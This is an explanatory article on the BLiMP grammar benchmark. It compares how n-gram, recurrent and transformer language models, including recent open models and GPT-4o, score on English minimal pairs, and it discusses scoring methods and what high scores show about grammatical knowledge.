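The last step is to combine the results for individual pairs into an overall score. BLiMP reports 81.5% for GPT-2, which is the share of all 67,000 pairs it got right. Every paradigm has 1,000 pairs, so each paradigm counts equally. A phenomenon with nine paradigms therefore counts four and a half times as much as one with two.

Weighting the 12 phenomena equally, rather than the 67 paradigms, raises GPT-2's score to 82.8%. This reduces the combined share of islands and argument structure, where GPT-2 scores below its average, from about a quarter (17 of 67 paradigms) to a sixth (2 of 12 phenomena). It also gives more weight to anaphor agreement, ellipsis and irregular forms, which have only two paradigms each and on which GPT-2 scores above its average.

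The effect is larger for some other models. In the table, the 5-gram is the simple model based on word counts, and the LSTM is a recurrent neural network trained on Wikipedia.

| | Equal weight for each paradigm | Equal weight for each phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| LSTM | 69.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-2 | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| Individual people | 88.6% | 89.2% |

Weighting each phenomenon equally increases the LSTM's lead over the 5-gram model from about 9 points to about 12. Much of the increase comes from anaphor agreement, where the LSTM scores 91.7% and the 5-gram model 47.9%. Equal weighting also reduces the gap between GPT-2 and individual people from 7.1 points to 6.4.

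Neither average measures knowledge of English grammar as a whole. The first gives more weight to phenomena for which linguists wrote more templates, and the second gives irregular participles the same weight as subject-verb agreement. The choice matters most when comparing results from different papers. Hu and Levy drew 30 pairs from each broad category of BLiMP, while Song and colleagues drew 10 from each paradigm, so the same model could get different "BLiMP" scores in the two studies.

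## Which areas of English grammar models handle well and badly

Language models handle agreement well and have the most trouble with islands. The first BLiMP results showed this, and it still holds for recent open models. When scored by probability, these models do no better overall than GPT-2 did in 2019. They often do much better when researchers ask them about the sentences, but asking helps little with islands.

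### The results in 2020

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right. The figures for people are for individual judgments, not majority votes.

| Phenomenon | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People | GPT-2's lead or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 47.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 | +2.1 |
| Ellipsis | 36.9 | 67.6 | 77.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 | +1.6 |
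| Determiner-noun agreement | 70.0 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 | +1.1 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 90.9 | −1.9 |
| Control/raising | 68.5 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 80.5 | 83.9 | −3.4 |
| Filler-gap | 60.2 | 73.9 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 86.9 | −5.6 |
| Binding | 64.4 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 80.1 | 87.3 | −7.2 |
| NPI licensing | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 | −9.2 |
| Argument structure | 71.9 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 78.3 | 90.0 | −11.7 |
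| Irregular forms | 79.5 | 89.1 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 97.0 | −12.9 |
| Island effects | 57.2 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 | −14.3 |
| Quantifiers | 53.5 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 86.6 | −15.3 |
| Overall | 61.2 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 | −7.1 |

GPT-2 matched or beat people on three phenomena and came within two points of them on subject-verb agreement. Its lowest score was on islands, but it was furthest behind people on quantifiers. On islands, the LSTM and Transformer-XL scored below the 50% expected from guessing and below the 5-gram model.

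Irregular forms don't fit the pattern. GPT-2 scored 13 points below people on pairs such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "Aaron broken the unicycle", even though the choice seems easy. It also scored below the LSTM, although it was the best model on every other phenomenon.

Warstadt and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 did better mainly because it was trained on more data, about 8 billion tokens compared with roughly 100 million for the other two neural models. Model size seems to have mattered little, since four versions of GPT-2 ranging from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters had nearly the same overall score. But data alone is not enough, as the 5-gram model was trained on 3.1 billion tokens and still came last.

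### Why some phenomena are harder

Agreement usually shows in the form of a word, such as "these" or the *s* on "disgusts", and almost every English text has many examples. GPT-2 and Transformer-XL lost less than 1.3 points of accuracy when the nouns had irregular plurals like "men", so they did not rely only on plural endings. The models had more trouble when another noun came between the subject and the verb. In "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", the singular "Cheryl" is right before "bake", which must agree with "sisters". Such nouns lowered accuracy by 22 points for GPT-2, 20 for the LSTM and 5 for Transformer-XL.

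The rules for negative polarity items and quantifiers depend more on meaning. "There aren't all lights darkening" is unacceptable even though every word has the right form. According to many semantic theories, sentences like this are bad because their parts contradict each other or presuppose something false. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that these restrictions are hard to learn from text.

Their explanation seems incomplete, however, because GPT-2 beat Transformer-XL by 24 points on NPIs but by only 2 on quantifiers. The trouble with quantifiers also seems to come largely from one paradigm. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) tested research models designed to build a structure for each sentence. These models scored about 98% on one of BLiMP's two paradigms on quantifiers with "there" and between 9% and 25% on the other.

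Scores far below 50% mean that the models consistently prefer the "bad" sentence, and the test sentences themselves may explain why. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) reports that the good sentences in the harder paradigm are very strange in meaning, while the bad ones are often fine if read another way.

*BLiMPPI* (2026), a newer benchmark for NPIs, points out that all of BLiMP's NPI pairs test the word "ever", so the NPI result covers only that word. *Under the Influence* (2026), which studies how training sentences affect what a model learns, used BLiMP for three other phenomena but replaced its NPI pairs because of problems with the data.

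Warstadt and colleagues were surprised by the weak results on argument structure, because a verb and its object are usually next to each other. Classifiers trained on CoLA had also seemed to do well in this area. The researchers suggest that a model has to learn what kind of event each verb describes. Many verbs also have a second use. "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" is bad, but "The spa boasts 10 pools" is fine, so a model will have seen "boast" with an object. People still got 90% of the argument structure pairs right.

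Islands are parts of a sentence that block an otherwise normal link between a word such as "who" and the gap it fills. The neural models' filler-gap scores show that they had learned a good deal about such links, but they had not reliably learned which parts of a sentence are islands. If a model has learned only that distant links are possible, nothing it has learned rules out "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?"

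### A forecast that did not carry over

Warstadt and colleagues also trained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on smaller amounts of text, starting at about 125,000 tokens, and measured how much accuracy rose each time the amount doubled. The LSTM gained about 6 percentage points per doubling on anaphor agreement and 0.78 points on NPIs.

These rates give a rough forecast. The LSTM scored 51.7% on NPIs after training on 83 million tokens, 36.4 points below people. At 0.78 points per doubling, it would need about 47 doublings to catch up:

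> 36.4 / 0.78 ≈ 47 doublings
> 83 million × 2⁴⁷ ≈ 10²² tokens

That is far more text than people have ever written. The table shows the same calculation for the other phenomena with published rates, along with GPT-2's actual scores.

| Phenomenon | LSTM's score | Points gained per doubling | People | Doublings needed | Tokens needed | GPT-2, with about 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
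| Anaphor agreement | 91.7 | 6.23 | 97.5 | 1 | 160 million | 99.6 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 85.4 | 4.26 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 250 million | 93.3 |
| Irregular forms | 89.1 | 3.90 | 97.0 | 2 | 340 million | 84.1 |
| NPI licensing | 51.7 | 0.78 | 88.1 | 47 | 10²² | 78.9 |
| Island effects | 46.6 | 0.36 | 84.9 | 106 | 10⁴⁰ | 70.6 |

Warstadt and colleagues estimated that the LSTM and Transformer-XL would need "well over" 10²⁰ training tokens to handle the hardest phenomena if their steady gains continued.

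The forecast would have been badly wrong for GPT-2. Going from 83 million to 8 billion tokens takes between six and seven doublings, which would have raised the LSTM's score on NPIs to about 57%, but GPT-2 scored 78.9%. On islands the forecast is 49%, and GPT-2 scored 70.6%. The forecast is too high for irregular forms, where the LSTM's rate implies human-level accuracy at 340 million tokens, but GPT-2 was still well below that level at 8 billion.

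One reason is that GPT-2 has a different design from the LSTM and was trained on a wide range of web pages, while the LSTM was trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia presumably contains few questions, so it offers little evidence about how English forms them. A rate measured on one model and one kind of text may not apply to others.

The straight line is also doubtful. Warstadt and colleagues suspected that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. On NPIs and islands, the LSTM was still near 50%, where such a curve is almost flat, so the slope there is of very little use for predicting when the steep part begins. Some progress also doesn't show up in accuracy, because a model can come closer to giving the good sentence the higher probability without getting more pairs right.

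Early training can move a model in the wrong direction. Manna and colleagues trained a version of Meta's OPT model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP at many points during training. For each paradigm, they compared how improbable the model rated the acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

| Preference during training | Paradigms |
|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 |
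| Wrong early and late | 24 |
| Right early, wrong late | 0 |

The model had formed its main preferences about a fifth of the way through training. Further training on the same text did not correct its errors in the 24 paradigms it got wrong, which include several on islands and argument structure. Common word sequences may explain some of the mistakes. In one island paradigm, the bad sentences contain frequent sequences such as "What is", while the good ones have "What" followed by a noun.

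This model was weak, with lower overall accuracy than even the 5-gram model, so its mistakes don't show what a larger model would learn. But they illustrate why extrapolating from early results can mislead. A model that consistently gives the wrong answer may look as if it will never learn the right one, even though another model with more and better data learns it.

### Scores pooled from 25 papers

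*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) collects BLiMP scores from 25 papers published up to July 2025. Eleven of the papers give results by phenomenon, with an average of 31 scores for each. The best model was at or above human level in 7 of the review's 11 categories.

Typical scores follow the same pattern as in 2020. The median was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for binding, argument structure, control and raising, NPIs, quantifiers and islands. Graichen and colleagues conclude that models do better on formal syntax than at the syntax-semantics interface. Ellipsis is an exception, since several models matched or beat people on it, but BLiMP tests only a few special cases of it.

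Models also tended to keep the same rank across phenomena. A model that outscored others on agreement usually outscored them on islands too, even if its island score was much lower than its agreement score. Larger models and those trained on more text generally did better.

These medians are a poor guide to current models, because most models in the pool are older. Many are relatives of BERT, and the best with a full set of scores was RoBERTa-large, from 2019. GPT-2 is just as old, yet its scores on binding, argument structure, control and raising, and NPIs were all above 75%, higher than the pooled medians. The pool includes many models weaker than GPT-2, so a low median does not mean that progress has stopped.

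### Recent models scored by probability

Newer models do surprisingly badly on BLiMP when researchers compare sentence probabilities. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested seven open models on the original BLiMP pairs. None had received instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Model | Original BLiMP, by probability |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81.9% |
| GPT-2 (2019, for comparison) | 81.5% |
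| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.4% |

Only one model beat GPT-2, and by less than half a point. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger model did slightly worse.

The most detailed results by phenomenon come from a benchmark that White and Arase made by regenerating BLiMP's pairs with words of controlled frequency. The next table covers only the pairs with common words. For the Yes/No scores, the researchers asked the models whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and counted a pair as correct if "Yes" was more probable for the acceptable sentence.

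| Phenomenon | GPT-2, original pairs | 2026 test, probability | 2026 test, Yes/No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 99.6 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 93.3 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| Irregular forms | 84.1 | 88.6 | 96.8 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 89.0 | 83.4 | 92.0 |
| Ellipsis | 86.6 | 81.0 | 87.9 |
| Binding | 80.1 | 78.2 | 83.8 |
| NPI licensing | 78.9 | 75.6 | 85.5 |
| Quantifiers | 71.3 | 74.9 | 80.2 |
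| Control/raising | 80.5 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| Argument structure | 78.3 | 73.1 | 84.6 |
| Filler-gap | 81.3 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| Island effects | 70.6 | 62.8 | 64.4 |

The probability column averages the seven models. The Yes/No column leaves out Gemma 4 E4B, which answered almost at random.

The regenerated pairs are somewhat harder than BLiMP's own, mainly because of a few paradigms on filler-gap dependencies, islands, and control and raising. If the published scores on the original pairs were used for those paradigms, the models' averages would rise to about 78% on filler-gap dependencies, 67% on islands, and 79% on control and raising. These averages are still slightly below GPT-2's, so the pattern across phenomena has hardly changed since 2020.

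The filler-gap average hides a sharp split. In five of the seven paradigms, the models were right on more than 90% of the regenerated pairs. The other two contain pairs like this:

> Brett knew what many waiters find.
> \*Brett knew that many waiters find.

On the original BLiMP, the models averaged 39.5% accuracy on pairs like "Brett knew what many waiters find" and "Brett knew that many waiters find", and 33.9% when more words separated "what" from the end of the sentence. They usually preferred the ungrammatical version with "that". "Brett knew that many waiters" is a more common opening, and only the end of the sentence shows that "find" has no object.

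### The same models when asked about the sentences

Models have learned more grammar since GPT-2. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) scored six models on all of the original BLiMP in several ways. In the table, "with a frame" means that they put "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence and compared the probabilities of the whole texts. For "A or B", they gave the model both sentences and had it pick one.

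| Model | Probability | Probability with a frame | A or B | Yes/No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.6 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 82.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 82.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2 57B | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2 57B, instruction-tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 86.8 |

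The frame helped every model, and the Yes/No question was the best method for all but one. Two models narrowly passed the human figure of 88.6%. Combining the two methods raised Qwen2's score to about 90%, 1.6 points above the human figure. Ide and colleagues describe 88.6% as a majority vote, but the majority-vote figure is 96.4%, about six points above the best combined score.

Asking models to pick between A and B worked less well than asking a Yes/No question, partly because some models tended to favour one letter. With every method, all the models had trouble when the bad sentence was a reordering of the good one. Detecting an unusual word isn't enough to solve these pairs.

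Instruction tuning slightly lowered the probability scores of all three models, but the effect can be much larger. On White and Arase's regenerated pairs, which include rare words, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B got 58.9% right by probability and 88.3% with the Yes/No question. Its probability score is far below GPT-2's, but this more likely reflects a change in how the tuned model rates sentences outside a conversation than a weaker knowledge of grammar. A probability score is therefore a poor guide to what such models have learned.

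### GPT-4o's results by phenomenon

Commercial models usually have scores only from prompting. *Explain-then-Process* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first 50 pairs from BLiMP's paradigms and asked which sentence was more acceptable. It ran the test three times, changing the order of the sentences, and averaged the results.

GPT-4o was right on every pair in both anaphor agreement paradigms, both irregular-form paradigms and five of the six subject-verb agreement paradigms. In the sixth, where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, it scored 94%. It scored at least 89% in every argument-structure paradigm, much better than GPT-2's average of 78%.

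Its failures were concentrated in a few paradigms. The table shows some of the lowest scores, with an example of each contrast.

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the patients' cleaning those banks upset. | Who had the patients' cleaning upset those banks. | 48% |
| Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes. | A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes. | 52% |
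| Brett knew what many waiters find. (tested with more words in between) | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 54% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized. | It's herself who criticized Karen. | 63% |
| Julia wasn't fun to talk to. | Julia wasn't unlikely to talk to. | 77% |

The lowest score is on the island paradigm where individual people also agreed least with BLiMP's labels, 61% of the time. Its sentences are so awkward that a wrong answer is weak evidence about a model's grammar. GPT-4o averaged about 83% over all eight island paradigms, close to people's 85%, and scored 99% on the simplest kind.

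Which of the two ellipsis paradigms is harder for language models depends on the test method. GPT-4o scored 82% on the first and 55% on the second. When White and Arase compared probabilities, the open models scored 63% on the first and 99% on the second.

With only 50 pairs per paradigm, differences of a few points may be noise. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and there are now much stronger models, which probably do better when asked in the same way.

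### What happens when a model gets an explanation

Scheinberg and colleagues noticed that models can often explain a rule they fail to apply. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned about the popsicle pair, it paraphrased both sentences, concluded that both were grammatical, and chose the wrong one as clearer. The paraphrases had lost the relevant difference, which is whether "ever" falls within the scope of "only".

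The researchers therefore asked a large model to explain the relevant rule to a beginner, in about 250 words and without full example sentences. They put this explanation before each question, a method they call grammar prompting. They tested it on 20 paradigms that were hard for GPT-4o. The table compares results for the plain question with those for the best overall version, which used explanations written by OpenAI's o1 and told the model to reason step by step.

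| Phenomenon | Paradigms | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, explanation and reasoning | Sonnet, plain question | Sonnet, explanation and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 2 | 81.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 | 100.0 |
| NPI licensing | 2 | 73.3 | 97.0 | 75.7 | 99.3 |
| Filler-gap | 3 | 75.3 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 97.8 |
| Ellipsis | 2 | 70.3 | 92.0 | 81.0 | 98.0 |
| Binding | 2 | 72.7 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 99.0 |
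| Control/raising | 3 | 86.0 | 94.7 | 84.7 | 95.8 |
| Argument structure | 1 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| Island effects | 5 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 68.8 | 74.9 |
| Average of the phenomena | | 78.0 | 92.7 | 79.8 | 95.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning alone raised GPT-4o's average to 84.9% and Sonnet's only to 80.3%, so the explanations account for much of the gain. In a separate comparison without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 90.2% with the right explanation and 75.8% with one about an unrelated rule. It scored only 77.8% when given the explanations for all the paradigms at once, apparently because it had trouble finding the relevant one.

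These results don't show that the models had already learned the rules. The model that wrote each explanation was given sample pairs from the paradigm, marked good and bad, so it could describe whatever distinguished them. Three solved examples without any explanation also raised GPT-4o to 94.5% and Sonnet to 97.3%. The larger models can evidently get these contrasts right with very little help. They may have already learned something relevant, or the pairs may follow an easy pattern.

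Of the phenomena where the models had much room to improve, they improved least on islands. One of Sonnet's failures suggests why. Given the pair about the patients and the banks, it correctly stated the rule that a question cannot move words out of a complex subject. But it took the subject to be "the patients' cleaning" instead of "the patients' cleaning those banks", so it applied the rule to the wrong part of the sentence.

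## Whether a high score shows that a model knows the rule

A model that gets 90% of the pairs in a category right may have learned the rule, or something simpler that gives the same answer on most of them. People who know a rule of English can apply it to every kind of sentence it covers, including sentences with distracting material or unfamiliar words. Warstadt and colleagues warn against treating a good result on a BLiMP phenomenon as proof of human-like knowledge. Stricter tests suggest that models have learned something quite general about number agreement. The results on filler-gap dependencies are harder to interpret.

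### One filler-gap rule, tested in both directions

Warstadt and colleagues illustrate their warning with four of BLiMP's filler-gap paradigms. All four contrast "that" with a question word such as "who" or "what", as in these simplified examples:

> Ann knows that the noise upset Chad.
> \*Ann knows who the noise upset Chad.

> Ann knows who the noise upset.
> \*Ann knows that the noise upset.

The same rule explains both pairs. In these sentences, a clause that starts with "who" must have a gap for "who" to fill, and a clause that starts with "that" must not have one. The first bad sentence has no gap, because "Chad" is where the gap should be. The second has a gap after "upset" and nothing to fill it. The link between a filler and its gap also appears in sentences that look quite different. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) compares "Who did the teacher like?" with "The author, the teacher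 liked." Both become unacceptable without the filler ("Did the teacher like?", "The teacher liked").

A model that had learned the rule should do well on both kinds of pair. The table gives the percentage right on each kind, both when the question word is close to the end of its clause and when it is further away. The last two rows are for the pairs regenerated with common words, which White and Arase used to test recent open models.

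| | No gap, close | No gap, further | Gap, close | Gap, further | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 83 | 81 | 18 | 20 | 51 |
| LSTM | 97 | 97 | 43 | 14 | 63 |
| Transformer-XL | 86 | 91 | 42 | 17 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 97 | 94 | 56 | 56 | 76 |
| People | 97 | 92 | 77 | 75 | 85 |
| Seven recent models, probability | 96 | 96 | 25 | 14 | 57 |
| Six of them, Yes/No question | 85 | 81 | 52 | 36 | 63 |

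A model that always preferred "that" would get everything right in the first two columns and everything wrong in the next two, for an average of 50%. The 5-gram model comes close to this. The LSTM's 97% in the first two columns is therefore little evidence that it has learned the rule. GPT-2 averages 76%, so it responds to the gap, but much less reliably than people do.

People also do worse on the pairs with a gap, so those pairs are probably harder. A strong preference for "that" could also hide some knowledge of the rule. To use invented numbers, suppose a model finds "that" 20 times as likely as "what" after "Brett knew", but finds the sentence 10 times as likely to end after "find" with "what" as with "that". This model has learned that "what" needs a gap, yet it still gives "Brett knew that many waiters find" twice the probability of the correct sentence, "Brett knew what many waiters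 find". A model can therefore score low on these pairs and still have learned something about the link between "what" and the gap.

### Why islands need four sentences

Islands raise a similar problem. One of BLiMP's island pairs is "What could Alan discover he has run around?" and "What could Alan discover who has run around?" A model may score the first higher only because "he" is more likely than "who" after "discover", whether or not anything has moved out of the clause.

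Warstadt and colleagues say that a forced choice between two sentences can't establish how models represent these links. They recommend a factorial design, which separately varies whether the sentence contains an island and whether a phrase moves out of that part of the sentence. The following example uses invented acceptability scores.

| | Ordinary clause | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves out | Who thinks that John bought a car? (0.9) | Who wonders whether John bought a car? (0.7) |
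| "What" moves out | What does Mary think that John bought? (0.5) | \*What does Mary wonder whether John bought? (−0.9) |

Moving "what" out of an ordinary clause lowers the score by 0.4, and using "whether" lowers it by 0.2. If these were the only two problems, the fourth sentence would score 0.3, but it scores −0.9. The difference of 1.2 is the island effect. Researchers can do the same subtraction with a model's log-probabilities. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that human judgments show extra penalties of this kind, which length and other non-structural factors can't explain.

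Studies that target islands give a more favourable picture than BLiMP does. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), they mostly find that pretrained models capture a variety of island effects. But models have failed to recognize known exceptions. For example, a phrase normally can't move out of "without reading the report", but "Which report did you file without reading?" is fine because "file" is also missing its object. A model that rejects such sentences has learned a rule that is too broad. Models trained on only 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two common kinds of island, although these tests were stricter. Children are sensitive to some islands by the age of three.

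The rule isn't entirely clear-cut. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) notes that whether people accept movement out of one of two joined phrases depends on the words in them. "What did she go to the store and buy?" sounds normal, although "what" has moved out of only one of the phrases joined by "and". A test that labels every such sentence as bad would penalize a model for correctly accepting this one.

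### Agreement with another noun in the way

If a verb comes right after its subject, a model can get agreement right just by learning which words often occur together. BLiMP therefore has two paradigms with a noun of the opposite number in between, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake" and "The sisters of Cheryl bake". With such nouns, the 5-gram model consistently preferred the ungrammatical sentence. Accuracy fell by 22 points for GPT-2, 20 for the LSTM and 5 for Transformer-XL, but all three stayed above chance. People also find agreement errors harder to detect when other words intervene, so some loss of accuracy is compatible with knowing the rule.

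Newer models have the same difficulty when researchers compare sentence probabilities. White and Arase found that a relative clause like "who met Cheryl" lowered the scores of seven recent models by a median of 22.3 points on the original BLiMP pairs, while a phrase like "of Cheryl" lowered them by 7.9. When they framed each sentence as "grammatically acceptable", the loss from the relative clause fell to 4.0 points. The models had evidently learned more about agreement than researchers could tell from their ordinary probabilities. One possible reason is that people often make this mistake.

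Success on these pairs still doesn't prove that a model can find the subject. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a model could pass by making every verb agree with the first noun. That shortcut would fail on "The sisters think that Cheryl bakes", where the first noun is plural but the second verb must be singular.

### The same grammar with rarer words

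Another way to test for a general rule is to use words that a model has rarely seen. Warstadt and colleagues suggested invented words, and White and Arase used real but rare ones in FreqBLiMP. They generated three new versions of all 67 BLiMP paradigms, one with common nouns, verbs and adjectives, one with rare ones and one with very rare ones. Each version has 1,000 pairs per paradigm. Names and grammatical words such as "the" and "that" stayed the same.

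| Words | Occurrences per 100 million words | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | about 300 to 30,000 | Andrea isn't avoided by Irene. | Andrea isn't responded by Irene. |
| Rare | about 25 to 160 | All fitters are lauded by most laymen. | All fitters are toiled by most laymen. |
| Very rare | about 2 to 16 | These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman. | These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman. |

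The new vocabulary is also much more varied. The original BLiMP uses about 2,600 different nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the 20 most frequent account for 14% of all their occurrences. The very rare version uses about 15,100, and its top 20 account for only 4%.

White and Arase tested seven base models and three instruction-tuned ones. They scored each model by probability, by probability with the frame, and by the Yes/No question. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score rose or fell from the common words to the very rare ones.

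| Model | Probability | Probability with a frame | Yes/No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −1.9 | −1.2 | −7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.9 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.4 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.8 | −0.1 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.6 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | −0.7 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | +1.7 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
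| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

These losses are small, even though rare words made the sentences far less probable. The base models lost only 0.6 to 2.6 points when scored by probability. (Gemma 4 E4B's Yes/No result means little because it was close to guessing even with common words.)

Familiar word combinations don't explain the models' success either. White and Arase looked up pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 9% of the pairs from the original BLiMP and 86% of those from the very rare version. Yet average accuracy, measured by probability, was only 3.7 points lower on the very rare version.

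However, the overall figures don't show the large differences between phenomena. The next table shows the average change from common to very rare words for the base models. The Yes/No column excludes Gemma 4 E4B.

| Phenomenon | Probability | Yes/No |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| Filler-gap | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Ellipsis | −4.9 | −1.0 |
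| Irregular forms | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Quantifiers | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| NPI licensing | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Control/raising | −3.3 | −4.0 |
| Binding | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| Island effects | −3.5 | −5.3 |
| Anaphor agreement | −4.9 | −5.6 |
| Argument structure | −3.8 | −8.1 |

The control and raising results are less reliable because there were too few suitable rare words, so the generator often used more common ones.

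Models did well with rare words when the form of the words gave the answer. Even a reader who doesn't know what a galangal is can tell that "galangals" is plural. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement improved with rare words, probably because common words can form misleading sequences. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" favours the wrong verb. The rare version has "zombis" instead of "sergeants", and "zombis have" is much less familiar.

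The largest losses came in paradigms that require knowledge of a particular word. Rejecting "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowing that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. On one of the two paradigms for passives, Yes/No accuracy fell from 91% to 76%. Accuracy on anaphor agreement fell more for gender (8.5 points) than for number (2.7 points). "Every opa isn't slicing himself" is acceptable because "opa" means grandfather, which the word's form doesn't show. The largest fall, from 91% to 73%, was in a binding paradigm that requires knowing the gender of nouns such as "bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun.

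These losses are weak evidence that the models don't know the rules. A person who has never met the verb "flounce" may understand English passives and still not know whether a passive sentence that uses it is acceptable. The agreement results are more informative, because they show that the models can apply a number rule to words they have seldom seen.

### Could faulty pairs explain the losses?

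The script was more likely to produce a pair that speakers can't judge when it used rarer words. White and Arase had three native speakers check 720 pairs from 12 paradigms. The speakers could pick a sentence or say they couldn't decide. The models had done worse with rare words on eight of the paradigms but not on three others.

| | Common words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| **Paradigms where models declined** | | |
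| People could not decide | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| People chose the intended sentence, when they decided | 97.7% | 87.7% |
| Models' Yes/No accuracy, all pairs | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Models' Yes/No accuracy, pairs that at least two people supported | 92.6% | 88.4% |
| **Paradigms where models did not decline** | | |
| People could not decide | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| People chose the intended sentence, when they decided | 98.4% | 98.4% |

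Removing the pairs without human support reduced the models' drop in score from common to very rare pairs from 6.7 points to 4.2, so unclear pairs may account for more than a third of the drop. This estimate is rough because the common and very rare pairs were separate samples and the filter removed a different share of each.

People had trouble in the same paradigms as the models. When the words were very rare, people reached a decision and chose the intended sentence only about 59% of the time. They cited unknown words in more than half of their "can't decide" answers. Unknown vocabulary therefore seems to affect people and models in a similar way, which is another reason not to attribute the models' lower scores to a lack of grammatical knowledge.

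Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, found much larger effects when they sorted existing test pairs by how common their words were. The largest version of GPT-2 got 96% of the subject-verb agreement pairs right when the words were common and 71% when they were rare. On relative clauses, its accuracy fell from 89% to 41%.

GPT-2 is older and smaller than most of White and Arase's models, which may explain part of the contrast. The method probably matters too, because White and Arase put new words into the same templates, while sorting existing pairs can produce groups that differ in structure as well as words. If the rare group has more pairs with intervening nouns, for example, that will lower its score. FreqBLiMP is therefore the better test of word frequency for recent models, but Liu and Kim's results are a reason not to assume that every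 model is as robust.

### The 2023 critique of template data

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues question whether BLiMP can show that a model has learned grammar at all. Warstadt and Bowman had argued that positive results are more meaningful than negative ones. In their view, if a model with no advantage over a child passes a test that requires grammar, then a learner of that kind can acquire grammar, while a failure shows only that one model failed. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that this argument works only if a model cannot pass without knowing grammar. Their simple hand-written rules got 84% of BLiMP right.

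BabyBERTa is a small neural model trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. Of two very simple models trained on the same text, one predicted each word from the four before it, and the other did the same with word classes such as "noun" and "verb". At least one of the two beat BabyBERTa on about a third of BLiMP's paradigms and on 11 of the 23 in Zorro, a similar benchmark with simpler words.

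BabyBERTa got only 61% of BLiMP right, so beating it on some paradigms is not difficult. The two simple models compared with it averaged 51% and 38%. At least one of them was right on 68% of the pairs, which is below the 75% that two people tossing coins would achieve by the same measure. The 68% figure is therefore weak support for the researchers' view that surface patterns are enough to get many pairs right. These comparisons count against strong claims about what BabyBERTa had learned, but they provide little evidence about larger models.

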